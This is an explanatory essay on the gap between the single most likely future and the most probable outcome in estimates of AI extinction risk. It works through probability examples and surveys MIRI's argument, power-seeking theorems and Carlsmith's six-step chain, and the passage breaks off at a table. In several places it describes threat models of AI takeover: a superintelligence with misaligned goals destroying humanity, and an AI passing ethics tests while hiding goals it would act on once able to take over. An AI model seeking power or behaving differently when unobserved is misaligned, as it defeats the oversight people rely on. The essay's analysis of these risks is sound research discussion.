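# The most likely world and the most probable outcome in estimates of extinction risk from AI

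## Two different claims about the future

An estimate of extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the probability someone assigns to AI causing human extinction. People who argue about such estimates often have one of two questions in mind without saying which. They may be asking which single course of events is most likely, or whether extinction is more likely than survival after adding up the probabilities of all the courses of events that lead to each. A person can consistently believe that the single most likely future is one in which humanity survives and that extinction is still more probable than survival.

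Suppose a forecaster divides the future into eight possible scenarios. She gives a 30% probability to the one in which developers keep control of their AI systems and humanity survives. She gives 10% to each of the other seven, in which humanity dies out in different ways, such as an engineered pandemic, a war between automated armies, or a slow loss of farmland to machine industry. The survival scenario is three times as likely as any other, but the total probability of extinction is 70% because it happens in all seven of the others.

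If the labels are swapped, the 30% story is one in which a single AI system seizes control and kills everyone, and the seven 10% stories are different ways of muddling through. The most likely story now ends in extinction, but the probability of survival is 70%. The distinction is therefore not a general argument for hope or for alarm, though people can misuse it in either direction by presenting the most likely story as the most probable outcome.

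In real forecasts too, the most probable outcome can differ from the outcome in the most likely scenario. Before the 2024 US presidential election, the forecaster Nate Silver ran 80,000 simulations of the vote, and Kamala Harris won 50.015 percent of them, as Liu reported in *Nate Silver's final forecast* (2024). Yet the most common pattern across the seven swing states, at 20 percent, was a sweep by Donald Trump, which is what happened. A Harris sweep was next, at 14 percent.

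### Credences, worlds and outcomes

The percentages in the eight-story example are credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates the idea with bets. A person with a credence of 0.7 in a claim would accept a price of $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. Nobody could collect on a ticket for human extinction, so here the price only illustrates the strength of the belief. Bets also show why a person's credences have to be consistent. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial would pay $105 for a ticket on each and lose $5 either way, because exactly one ticket will return $100. Two people can each avoid that mistake and still disagree widely about extinction, because consistency alone does not determine what credences they should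 start with.

A world is one possible course of events. Philosophers use "possible world" for something complete, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* defines as an all-inclusive situation. Forecasters can't list worlds in that much detail, so they describe them at a chosen level of detail. For example, "developers keep control and humanity survives" covers an enormous number of complete histories that differ in details such as election results and the weather. Choosing a different level of detail can change which world is most likely.

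An outcome is a class of worlds that share a feature of interest, such as human survival. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in it, a rule that philosophers call additivity:

P(extinction) = 7 × 0.10 = 0.70

The same outcome can include very different worlds. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI and economic growth, describes three scenarios without extinction. Transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy, may never arrive. It may arrive but not take over. Or it may take over and be both well aligned with human interests and corrigible, which means that people can still correct it. These scenarios would bring, roughly, more of the same, faster growth, and abundance, respectively. Two other scenarios lead to doom, and the paper's probability of doom is the sum of their probabilities.

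Adding the probabilities of the scenarios on a list gives a reliable total only when the list has no overlaps and no gaps, which makes it a partition. Lists of AI disasters tend to have overlaps. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch, 2025) classifies scenarios in which all or almost all humans die, and it sorts the intentional killings by whether a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself intended them. A scenario in which a government and its AI system both intend to kill fits two of these categories, and counting it under both would overstate the total. Critch avoids this by placing each scenario in the first category that fits. A cruder fix for gaps is to add a "something else" category, though a forecaster then has to estimate how much of that category ends in extinction.

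The most likely world is the single world with the highest probability, which statisticians call the mode. Once the worlds are divided into outcomes, the most probable outcome is the one whose worlds have the highest total probability. Forecasts of a quantity, such as the year something happens, also have a median, the value with half the probability on each side, and a mean, the average weighted by probability. The eight stories have a mode but no median or mean, since they come in no particular order.

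### Extinction and existential catastrophe

The outcomes discussed so far are survival and extinction. Much of the writing on AI risk uses a wider category, existential catastrophe, which covers human extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Besides extinction, Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, includes a collapse of civilization with no recovery and an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilization continues in a terrible form. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples: a nuclear war could leave a small population permanently at subsistence level, or an oppressive regime could use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. She also points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the worry must be that extinction happens early.

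Permanent disempowerment is the AI outcome that matters most for interpreting risk estimates. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes it as a future in which people might remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real influence over the direction of civilization. The paper defines extinction strictly, as no living humans, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not qualify. Under its definitions, extinction, irreversible collapse and disempowerment can overlap, so their probabilities should not be added together.

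The answer can reverse depending on which category a speaker has in mind. In the swapped list, one extinction world has a probability of 30% and seven survival worlds have 10% each. Suppose that in three of the survival worlds, people have permanently lost control of their future. The probability of extinction is still 30%, but the probability of existential catastrophe, which includes both outcomes, is 60%. In this example, it is true both that humanity will probably survive and that it is probably heading for an existential catastrophe.

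The informal term p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, does not help much here because speakers differ on what counts as doom and by when. *The Economics of p(doom)* defines doom as extinction or permanent disempowerment, but in the same sentence describes the paths that make it up as leading to extinction. The speaker in *Will AI end everything?*, a talk on how to guess at the risk, more carefully separates whether AI will kill all humans from whether it will take control of a long-term future that humans had hoped to shape. The talk is mostly about the second question. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that avoiding extinction within a fixed period differs from avoiding it in the longer run.

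### Three things people call "worlds"

The word "world" can mean a course of events, but it can also mean a risk hypothesis, which is a view of how dangerous AI is. People use it in the second sense when they talk about "worlds where alignment is easy", alignment being the task of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. A risk hypothesis does not settle what happens. If alignment is easy, people may still destroy themselves through carelessness, and if it is hard, they may get lucky or stop in time. Each risk hypothesis therefore has its own probability of extinction, whereas a course of events, described far enough, either contains extinction or does not. A person's expected risk is the average of those probabilities, weighted by their credence in each hypothesis.

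The word "world" has another sense in physics. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which goes back to Hugh Everett's 1957 work, every possible result of a quantum experiment occurs, each in its own newly created world, often called an Everett branch. All these branches exist, whereas only one of a forecaster's worlds will be actual.

"World" can mean a course of events or a risk hypothesis, and the two senses are easy to confuse. On LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, someone asked where to read about the community's "informal many-world model", such as talk of worlds where alignment is easy and worlds where it is hard. The answers, in *What to read on the informal multi world model*, mostly agreed, correctly, that quantum mechanics has nothing to do with it. One explained the worlds as "outcomes of a probabilistic world model". Another compared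 them to the remark that a coin comes up heads in 50% of worlds, which expresses a degree of belief about the coin. But the answers did not distinguish a course of events, such as a coin landing heads, from a risk hypothesis, such as "alignment is easy".

One participant thought the habit of speech was harmful, and argued that even under many-worlds physics, AI could kill everyone in every branch that descends from the present. A critic replied that this was almost certainly false, because there are so many branches that any halfway realistic way for humanity to survive, such as a last-minute technical fix or luck in how an AI's motives form, will happen in at least one of them.

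The critic may well be right that some branches survive, but this makes almost no difference to the probability of survival. The critic gave the example of a computer with error correction, which gets a calculation wrong only if cosmic rays flip 200 separate bits, each with a probability of one in a trillion. The chance of failure is 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰, yet branches in which the calculation fails still exist. Since even an event this improbable happens in some branch, knowing that some branch survives gives almost no information about whether to expect survival. The critic conceded that the existence of surviving branches does not mean they hold most of the probability of things going well.

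In many-worlds physics, the probability of a result depends on the weight of the branches where it occurs, not merely on whether such a branch exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) gives each world a "measure of existence" and has observers set their probability for a result in proportion to the total measure of all the worlds with that result. In its example, one result has a probability of 1/3 and the other 2/3, although both certainly occur. The entry offers this rule as a postulate, and philosophers and physicists still dispute whether it can be derived.

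One participant in the exchange also wrote, mistakenly, that a 99% chance of annihilation guarantees survivors in 1% of worlds. That is true of worlds in the forecaster's sense, since it only restates her credence, but it does not hold for branches. A program with a bug that makes it return 62 when the right answer is 63 will return 62 in practically every branch. A programmer who is 50% sure that the bug is there therefore believes that either nearly all branches will see the wrong answer or nearly none will, not that half will. Similarly, a process already in motion could have settled whether humanity survives, in which case the 99% would measure only how little anyone knows about the result.

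### Four everyday sentences

In ordinary speech, people rarely make clear which of the two claims they mean. The first list, with one survival world at 30% and seven extinction worlds totaling 70%, is useful for testing some common phrases.

"The most likely scenario is that we survive" is true on that list if "scenario" means a single course of events, and false if it means an outcome. The word is closer in meaning to a single course of events, but many people use it for an outcome, and a listener can tell which is meant only by asking what the other scenarios are.

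"We will probably survive" is less ambiguous. "Probably" normally means a chance of more than half, so this is a claim about the most probable outcome, and it is false on the first list. A speaker can make this mistake honestly by noticing that survival is the largest entry and not adding up the rest.

"In most worlds we die" has at least four readings. It can mean that worlds ending in extinction hold most of the probability, which is the claim about outcomes and is true here. It can also mean that most worlds by count end in extinction, here seven out of eight, but a count alone doesn't show which outcome is more probable. If one survival world has a probability of 60% and eight extinction worlds have 5% each, eight of the nine worlds end in extinction, yet survival is more likely. The speaker may also mean that most of the risk hypotheses they take seriously make extinction likely, or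 may be talking about Everett branches.

"The default outcome is extinction" often means that extinction is the most probable outcome. It can also be a claim about what happens if nobody does more to prevent extinction. Suppose someone puts extinction at 90% if people do not act and at 10% if they do, and is 80% confident that they will act. Her overall probability of extinction is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. She can consistently say that extinction is the default and that humanity will probably survive.

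## Computing both answers from a list of worlds

To check whether "we will probably survive" fits her own beliefs, a forecaster needs a list of worlds, a probability for each, and some addition. Risk analysts have worked this way for decades. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define a risk as a table in which each line holds a scenario, its probability and the damage it would do. For questions about extinction, the damage column needs only two entries, extinction and survival. The procedure is then:

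1. Write down worlds that do not overlap. Kaplan and Garrick note that each line is really a category ("pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes), so no event should fit on two lines.
2. Add a line for everything nobody thought of.
3. Give each line a probability, so that the whole column sums to 1.
4. Find the world with the highest probability. This is the most likely world.
5. Sort the worlds into outcomes and add up the probabilities within each. The outcome with the highest total is the most probable outcome.

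In symbols, where w is a world, O is an outcome, and "arg max" means whichever item makes the number after it largest:

most likely world = arg max P(w), over all worlds w

P(O) = Σ P(w), over the worlds w in O

most probable outcome = arg max P(O), over all outcomes O

Kaplan and Garrick proposed the extra line in answer to critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a US assessment of nuclear accidents. The critics said they would never trust the result, because the possible accidents are endless and any list is finite. Kaplan and Garrick replied that analysts can treat the missing scenarios as one more category and ask what evidence bears on its probability. Analysts always know that nothing in the category has happened yet, because they would have listed it if it had. This is some evidence of a low probability for machines that have run for years, but much weaker evidence for AI systems more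 capable than any in existence, which have no operating record.

The extra line for the remainder can decide which outcome is most probable. Suppose the listed extinction worlds total 40%, the listed survival worlds total 45%, and the remainder is 15%. If more than two thirds of the remainder ends in extinction, extinction is the most probable outcome, and otherwise survival is. The remainder should not count as the most likely world, however large it is, because it combines many worlds that nobody has described.

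### Ten dangers and six steps

Suppose humanity faces ten dangers in a row and survives each with probability 0.9. There are eleven possible worlds, ten in which humanity dies at one of the dangers and one in which it survives them all. The probability of surviving all ten is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 34.9%. The next most likely world, death at the first danger, has a probability of 10%. Survival is therefore the most likely single world, even though the probabilities of the ten extinction worlds add up to 65.1%.

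Now suppose that a catastrophe needs six steps, each with probability 0.8, and that humanity survives if any step fails. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI has this structure. Catastrophe is the most likely single course of events, at 26.2%, but the courses in which humanity survives add up to 73.8%.

| Where the sequence stops | Ten dangers (stopping means extinction) | Six steps (stopping means survival) |
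|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 8.1% | 12.8% |
| 4 | 7.3% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 8.2% |
| 6 | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| 7 | 5.3% | |
| 8 | 4.8% | |
| 9 | 4.3% | |
| 10 | 3.9% | |
| It never stops | 34.9% (survival) | 26.2% (catastrophe) |
| **All the ways of stopping** | **65.1%** | **73.8%** |

The two cases have the same structure with the outcomes swapped. In both, the sequence can run to its end in only one way but can stop early in many. Multiplying the probabilities is valid even if the dangers or steps aren't independent, as long as each probability is conditional on everything that came before. For instance, the 0.9 for the fifth danger must be the chance of surviving it given that humanity survived the first four.

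Whether the two answers differ depends on the number of dangers. With six or fewer, survival is both the most likely world and the most probable outcome. With seven to 21, survival is still the most likely world, but extinction is the more probable outcome. With 22 or more, the chance of surviving them all falls below the 10% chance of dying at the first, so death at the first danger becomes the most likely world and both answers are extinction. For a chain of steps that each have a probability of 0.8, the answers differ when there are four to seven steps.

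### When the answers must agree

If one world has a probability above one half, its outcome does too, so every other outcome is less probable. The two answers then agree, however the forecaster groups the other worlds.

The two answers must also agree, even if no world reaches one half, when the most likely world has a higher probability than the total for each rival outcome. If the most likely world is a survival world at 40%, and all the extinction worlds together have 35%, survival is also the most probable outcome, regardless of where the remaining 25% lies. This test is useful when someone can put an upper limit on the rival total without working out every world in it. The answers may still agree when the test fails. If the most likely world is a survival world at 30%, other survival worlds total 35%, and extinction has 35%, both answers are survival, but seeing this requires adding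 up the survival worlds.

The two answers also agree when the probabilities in the list are "big-stepped", which *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) defines as each world having a higher probability than all the less likely worlds put together. Four worlds with probabilities of 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15 meet this condition. *A Unified framework for order-of-magnitude confidence relations* (2012) explains that in such a list, no group of worlds that are each less likely than a given world can be more probable than that world. The two answers still agree after new evidence rules worlds out. If the 8/15 world turns out to be impossible, the 4/15 world has 4/7 of the remaining probability, which is again more than half. But the probabilities have to fall by roughly half or more from each world to the next, so a forecaster who can think of several comparably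 likely ways for things to go wrong, or right, will not have such a list.

When none of these conditions holds, the probability of the most likely world is only a lower bound on the probability of its outcome. In the six-step case, someone who knows only that the most likely survival world has a probability of 20% can conclude that survival is at least 20% likely, but the true figure is 73.8%. Someone who knows only that the catastrophe world has a probability of 26.2% can conclude that survival is at most 73.8% likely. To conclude that it is exactly 73.8% likely, they must also know that there are no other catastrophe worlds.

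### More than two outcomes

Unless there are only two outcomes, the most probable one can have a probability below one half, in which case it is more likely not to happen than to happen.

The five AI futures in Aaronson and Barak's *Five Worlds of AI* show this with real forecasts. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls. In Futurama, AI remains a tool and changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, mostly for the better. AI-Dystopia has similar technology, but it brings mass surveillance and enriches a tiny elite. In Singularia, AI systems improve themselves and treat people as benevolent gods would. In Paperclipalypse, such systems wipe out humanity.

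The forecasting site Metaculus then asked its users *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). With 230 forecasters, Futurama led at 27.1%, followed by AI-Dystopia at 24.7%, Singularia at 20%, Paperclipalypse at 16.5% and AI-Fizzle at 11.8%. Once 245 forecasters had taken part, Futurama was at 30.6%, still far below 50%.

The most probable outcome depends on the question. Sorting the 230-forecaster figures into good, bad and roughly unchanged futures gives 47.1% for good (Futurama and Singularia), 41.2% for bad (AI-Dystopia and Paperclipalypse) and 11.8% for roughly unchanged. Good is the most probable of the three outcomes, but its probability is below 50%. If the question is only about extinction, the figures give 16.5% for extinction and about 84% for survival, assuming the other four worlds all count as survival.

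However, the five worlds overlap and may not cover every future. Aaronson and Barak say that they are not trying to be exhaustive, that the future could be a mixture, and that humanity could move from one world to another over time. They also say that some people might call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia. When a commenter asked where a world of cyborgs would fit, Aaronson replied that it probably belonged to Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on what one thinks of life as a cyborg. The Metaculus forecasters had to divide 100% among the five worlds, with no option for anything else, so their figures are more useful for showing how the addition works than as evidence about the risk.

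Philosophers who study guessing have noticed that people naturally name the leading candidate even when it will probably lose. In an example from *Assertion is Weak* (Mandelkern and Dorst, 2022), Claire holds 500 tickets in a lottery and 1,500 of her coworkers hold one each. If someone asks who will win, "I think Claire will win" is a natural answer, though her chance is one in four.

Teague, in *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry*, thinks that such answers hide a problem. Latif has offers from four law schools, and past applicants with the same offers chose Yale 38% of the time, Harvard 30%, Stanford 20% and NYU 12%. The best guess about where he will go is Yale, but the best guess about whether he will go to Yale is that he won't. A common defense of making both guesses is that they answer different questions, and a guess is good or bad only as an answer to a particular question. Teague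 objects that people often answer a large question by breaking it into smaller ones, as in the game Twenty Questions. Someone wondering where Latif will go may sensibly start by wondering whether he will go to Yale, and her two guesses then contradict each other within a single inquiry.

The objection is reasonable when applied to guesses, but the probabilities are consistent, because a person can give Yale a 38% chance and "not Yale" a 62% chance. She goes wrong if she treats the 62% as a settled "no" when she answers the next question. If she did that for each school, she would rule out all four, although Latif must go to one of them. Similarly, the best guesses for "How will the arrival of advanced AI go?" and "Will it end in extinction?" can contradict each other, so a forecaster who moves between the questions should carry over the probabilities, not the guesses.

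### How the division changes the most likely world

In the ten-danger case, counting "humanity gets through all ten" as a single world is the forecaster's choice. A forecaster might instead split it into four equally likely versions, for example by which country leads the world afterward, each with a probability of 8.7%. The most likely world is then death at the first danger, at 10%, but the totals are still 34.9% for survival and 65.1% for extinction.

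A forecaster can change which world is most likely by describing one outcome in more detail. Splitting a world never changes the total probability of its outcome, provided every piece stays in that outcome. A claim about the most likely world therefore means little until the speaker explains how they divided the possibilities into worlds. Describing all the worlds in about the same detail helps, but there is no exact standard for equal detail.

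The classification of extinction scenarios by Critch and his co-author Jacob Tsimerman is a rare case of a published division with explicit rules. The paper illustrates each of its five categories with a story:

- Unintentional: robots come to dominate the economy and politics, covering farmland with solar panels pays better than growing food, and most people starve.
- Intended by states: countries program their drone fleets to retaliate automatically, and small border violations escalate into a global war.
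- Intended by other institutions: robotics companies end up fighting governments, and one company releases a pathogen after secretly making a vaccine for its own staff.
- Intended by individuals: small groups who want humanity dead rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until they have removed the points of failure.
- Intended by AI: an AI system that runs a social media service obtains a more general AI, the two take power, and the AI systems later turn people into building material.

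A scenario counts as intentional even if someone intended to kill only some people, as long as nearly everyone dies as a result. Any killing is either intended by someone or not, so the five categories cover every case.

The first-match rule, which removes the overlaps, also affects which category looks most dangerous. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to killings that only a state intends, 7% to killings that only an AI system intends, and 4% to killings that both intend. The paper puts states before AI in the order, so states get 9% and AI gets 7%. If AI came before states, AI would get 11% and states would get 5%, with the same total of 16%.

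The classification would need additions to be usable for computing a probability of extinction. Critch and Tsimerman assign no probabilities. They leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, and they include disasters that kill almost everyone but leave some survivors. A full list would need separate lines for those cases, and at least one for futures without such a disaster.

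When worlds differ in a quantity that can take any value in a range, such as a speed or a date, there is no natural choice of most likely world. Each exact value has a probability of zero, so forecasters compare densities, meaning probability per unit of the scale, and the peak of a density can move when the scale changes. Suppose someone thinks that the world's stock of robots will take between one and two years to double, with every length of time in that range equally likely. If the same beliefs are expressed in doublings per year, the range runs from 0.5 to 1. The lower half of that range, from 0.5 to 0.75, covers doubling times from 16 months to two years, so it has a probability of two thirds. The density is highest at 0.5, which makes the slowest growth look most likely even though no doubling time stood out when the scale was years.

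*Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) makes the same point with a coin and proposes a density whose peak does not move when the scale changes, but this requires choosing a way to measure distances between values. *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) describes the problem as subtle but says it disappears in practice once people divide the range into meaningful intervals. That gives a most likely interval, but the answer depends on where they divide the range. The probability of an outcome does not depend on the scale, so the chance that the robots double in less than 18 months is 50% on either one.

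### The same distinction in computer science

Computer scientists have separate names for the two calculations. They often work with Bayesian networks, which are models that give each variable a table of probabilities depending on the variables that influence it. The "most probable explanation" is the likeliest complete assignment of values to all the unknown variables, which corresponds to the most likely world. "Marginal MAP" (for maximum a posteriori) is the likeliest assignment for the variables someone cares about, after adding up over all the others. It corresponds to the most probable outcome. If B stands for the variables of interest and A for the rest, the two calculations are:

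most probable explanation = arg max P(A, B), over all values of A and B

marginal MAP = arg max Σ P(A, B), adding over A and then choosing B

*Variational Algorithms for Marginal MAP* (Liu and Ihler, 2013) shows the difference with a small example. In the version with numbers in *Approximate MMAP by Marginal Search* (2020), Alice drives on 87.5% of rainy days and 50% of sunny ones.

| | Walks | Drives | Total |
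|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Rainy | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The most likely combination is that it rains and Alice drives, but the most likely weather is sunny, so reading the weather off the most likely combination gives the wrong answer. Liu and Ihler point out that this answer can also change with Alice's habits, even though her habits don't affect the weather. If she drove on 90% of sunny days, "sunny and drives" would rise to 0.54 and become the most likely combination. The example works like the split survival world, because the most likely combination is a rainy one only when Alice's habits divide the sunny days evenly.

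The most probable explanation gives the best chance of getting every variable right, while marginal MAP gives the best chance of getting just the variables of interest right. Liu and Ihler say that researchers tend to use the first where marginal MAP would be more appropriate, perhaps because efficient methods for finding the most probable explanation are widely available. Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, give the example of diagnosing a faulty machine. An engineer wants to know which parts have failed, not the value of every signal passing between them. The most probable explanation usually does not contain the most probable set of failed parts, and picking the most probable condition of each part separately does not generally find that set either.

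Park and Darwiche also explain why the two calculations differ in difficulty. To find the most probable explanation, a computer has to search an enormous number of worlds, but it can easily compute the probability of any one of them. To find the probability of an outcome, it has to add up the probabilities of all the worlds in that outcome. Marginal MAP generally requires both the search and the addition, and is believed to be harder than either alone. With only extinction and survival to compare, there is almost nothing to search, so the addition is the hard part. That may be one reason people who discuss the future find it easier to offer a single vivid story than the total probability of an outcome.

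The problem also arises with sequences of events over time. Hidden Markov models, which are used to recognize speech and find genes in DNA, describe a system that moves through hidden states while an observer sees only indirect signals of them. The usual method finds the Viterbi path, the single most probable sequence of states. Lember and Koloydenko (2010), in *A generalized risk approach to path inference based on hidden Markov models*, warn that this path may be untypical, and that many similar paths can together have a higher probability. They compare it to tossing a biased coin. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 40 tails.

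In gene finding, researchers often care only about broad labels, such as whether a stretch of DNA lies inside a gene, and many different paths can produce the same labels. Lember and Koloydenko note that in such cases the labels of the Viterbi path are generally worse than the labels with the highest total probability. *Branch-and-bound method for calculating Viterbi path in triplet Markov models* (2025) also describes Viterbi paths as often inaccurate, with systematic errors.

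The main alternative is to choose the most probable state at each step separately. This maximizes the expected number of correct states, but *Estimation of Viterbi path in Bayesian hidden Markov models* (2018) explains that the resulting sequence may be impossible, because it can include a transition that has zero probability in the model. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a treaty this year followed by peace next year, a 30% chance of an arms race followed by war, and a 30% chance of an economic collapse followed by war. The most likely event is a treaty this year and war next year, at 40% and 60% respectively. A writer who combines these two will predict a treaty followed by war, which has no chance of happening. A year-by-year scenario for AI can also be impossible, even if every entry is the best guess for its year.

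### When a few worlds hold most of the probability

Addition is easier if a handful of worlds hold most of the probability and the rest hardly matter. Druzdzel (2013), in *Some Properties of Joint Probability Distributions*, works out when to expect this. The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of everything that happens in it, so its logarithm is a sum:

ln P(w) = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ

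A world's probability is a product of individual probabilities pᵢ, so its logarithm is the sum of the terms ln pᵢ. By the central limit theorem, sums of many random quantities tend toward a bell curve. If we draw worlds at random, with each equally likely to come up regardless of its probability, the logarithms of their probabilities will therefore roughly follow a bell curve. The probabilities themselves will then be very unequal, often differing by many orders of magnitude. The share of the total held by the top few worlds depends on how extreme the individual probabilities are. In Druzdzel's derivation, a few worlds dominate when the means and variances of the terms ln pᵢ add up to zero or more.

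For events with two possible results, that threshold lies almost exactly at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, where the mean (−1.204) and variance (1.207) sum to nearly zero. At 0.8 and 0.2, they sum to −0.44, well below the threshold. The theorem gives only an approximation, so nothing changes abruptly at the threshold, but exact counts show the same pattern. Ten independent events with two results each produce 1,024 worlds. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the 56 most likely worlds account for 93% of the total probability. If they are 0.7 and 0.3, it takes more than 580 worlds to reach 93%, and the most likely world has a probability of only 2.8%.

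Druzdzel also examined part of ALARM, a medical model for monitoring patients under anesthesia. The 13 variables he chose had 525,312 possible combinations. The most likely combination had a probability of 0.52, the top 11 had a combined probability of 0.75, and the top 59 had a combined probability of 0.91 (the paper gives 49, but its counts add up to 59).

He argues that the probabilities in a model tend to be extreme when people understand the subject well, and closer to even when they do not. Doctors know a great deal about anesthesia, but nobody knows as much about how advanced AI will affect the world. A forecaster who is honest about her uncertainty should therefore expect many worlds with small probabilities, and should not stop adding after the first few.

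Even when a few worlds hold most of the probability, the most likely world may have the less probable outcome. Suppose the ten events at 0.9 are humanity surviving each of the ten dangers, and a world is defined by which dangers would be fatal. The 11 most likely worlds then hold 74% of the probability. Humanity survives in the most likely of these and dies in the other ten.

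## Judging whether many paths lead to one outcome

Adding up the probabilities of different worlds requires a list of those worlds, and some of the people most worried about AI think nobody could write one. They think extinction is probable even though they can't say how it would happen. These two claims are compatible. When a beginner plays Stockfish, the strongest chess program, anyone can predict that the beginner will lose, but nobody can predict the moves. So many games are possible that even the most likely one has a tiny probability, yet the games Stockfish wins have nearly all the probability between them.

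The claim that many paths lead to one outcome needs a reason that also covers the paths nobody has thought of, because a long list of possible paths doesn't establish the claim by itself.

### Why the end might be easier to predict than the route

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer such a reason in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect everyone to die if anyone uses anything like current methods to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. They consider this "an easy call", unlike the question of whether humanity will build it soon. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has studied alignment for two decades. Rob Bensinger and colleagues made the same case more briefly, and independently of the book, in MIRI's *The Problem*, also published in 2025.

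MIRI argues that an AI system able to carry out long, difficult projects has to keep pursuing its objective when obstacles come up. It also argues that developers can't reliably choose that objective, because they train systems on behavior and can't check which goals result. In the same way, evolution favored people who reproduced, but they ended up with a taste for sugar and fat. MIRI thinks guessing a superintelligence's final goal is hopeless, just as nobody could have guessed that humans would prefer frozen ice cream to melted. But more resources and fewer rivals would help with almost any goal, and people use resources and might build a rival system. MIRI concludes that a superintelligence would wipe people out, deliberately or as a side effect, whatever its final goal.

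MIRI takes the chess comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes the world as a larger chessboard on which machines may one day make better moves than people. The comparison works because Stockfish finds another attack if the beginner blocks one, so closing off a single route barely changes the result. MIRI also compares humanity to crabgrass on a construction site. The builders have nothing against the crabgrass, but it dies whether they are building a school or a parking lot.

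Both analogies assume the most disputed point, that the more capable side has goals incompatible with the other side's. People can predict the chess result because they have a vast record of games and know that Stockfish is trying to win. They can predict the fate of the crabgrass because they know that builders clear the ground. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence, and the prediction fails if its goals are compatible with human survival. The analogies make it plausible that a far more capable system with incompatible goals would find some way to win, but they don't help estimate how likely such a system is to exist.

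### Counting goals and weighing them

MIRI argues that incompatible goals are likely because most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. It compares humanity's situation to drawing a ticket in a lottery where most tickets lose, and warns against the mistake of saying "I'll either win the lottery or lose it, so my chances are 50%."

The warning is correct, but it also applies to MIRI's own inference from "most possible goals are bad" to "a bad goal is probable." The lottery player's mistake is to give two outcomes equal probabilities without a good reason. Anyone who makes MIRI's inference gives roughly equal probabilities to all possible goals, which also needs a reason. Equal probabilities are justified for lottery tickets because the draw gives every ticket the same chance, but developers don't select an AI system's goals by a random draw.

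The probability of a bad outcome depends on how likely each goal is, as well as on what would follow from it:

P(bad outcome) = Σ P(g) × P(bad outcome | g), over all goals g

Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals, of which 990 would lead to disaster and 10 would not. If all are equally likely, the probability of disaster is 99%. If training makes each good goal 99 times as likely as each bad one, the probability is 50%. If training makes each good goal 1,000 times as likely, it is 9%.

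The count still matters because it determines how selective training has to be. If bad goals outnumber good ones by a billion to one, training must favor each good goal by a billion to one to reach even odds. Training does select this strongly for some things. Almost no random string of letters is an English sentence, yet language models routinely write English sentences. But developers can't check a model's goals the way they can check its sentences, so much of the disagreement is about whether selecting for good behavior also selects for good goals.

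Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the counting argument in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains their theorem with an agent that can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Shutting down leads to a single state that lasts forever, while each room contains several states that the agent can move between. Most ways of reshuffling the values that the agent gives to the states put the highest value in a room, because the rooms contain more states, and in this sense "most" goals favor staying switched on.

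Thorstad, a philosopher, objects that the reshufflings are not a forecast of anything. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favor going there. Either developers can make AI safe by offering it a sufficiently large Dreamland, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Similarly, splitting a survival world into four versions in the ten-danger case changed the number of worlds without changing the probability of survival.

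He also imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Half of the ways to assign those two values to the two actions favor robbery. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three quarters of the possible assignments favor a crime. But his chance of committing one has hardly changed, because his values came from his upbringing and character rather than from random shuffling.

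This is a good objection to the count, but it doesn't show that training will give a superintelligence decent values, and Thorstad's evidence for that claim is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. MIRI's position is that an AI system can answer an ethics test the way its developers want without having human values, and that its behavior while it has no chance of taking over is a poor guide to what it would do if it had one. A refusal in a chat can't settle whether MIRI is right, but it does suggest that training moves systems a long way from a random draw. MIRI's case therefore has to rest on its reasons for thinking that training instills the wrong goals, and the lottery comparison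 adds nothing to those.

### Catastrophe as a chain of six steps

Other writers start from what would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. The best-known example is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. He estimates the probability of each of six steps happening by 2070, assuming that any earlier steps have happened.

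| Step | Credence | Chance that the chain stops here | The same, taking step 1 as true |
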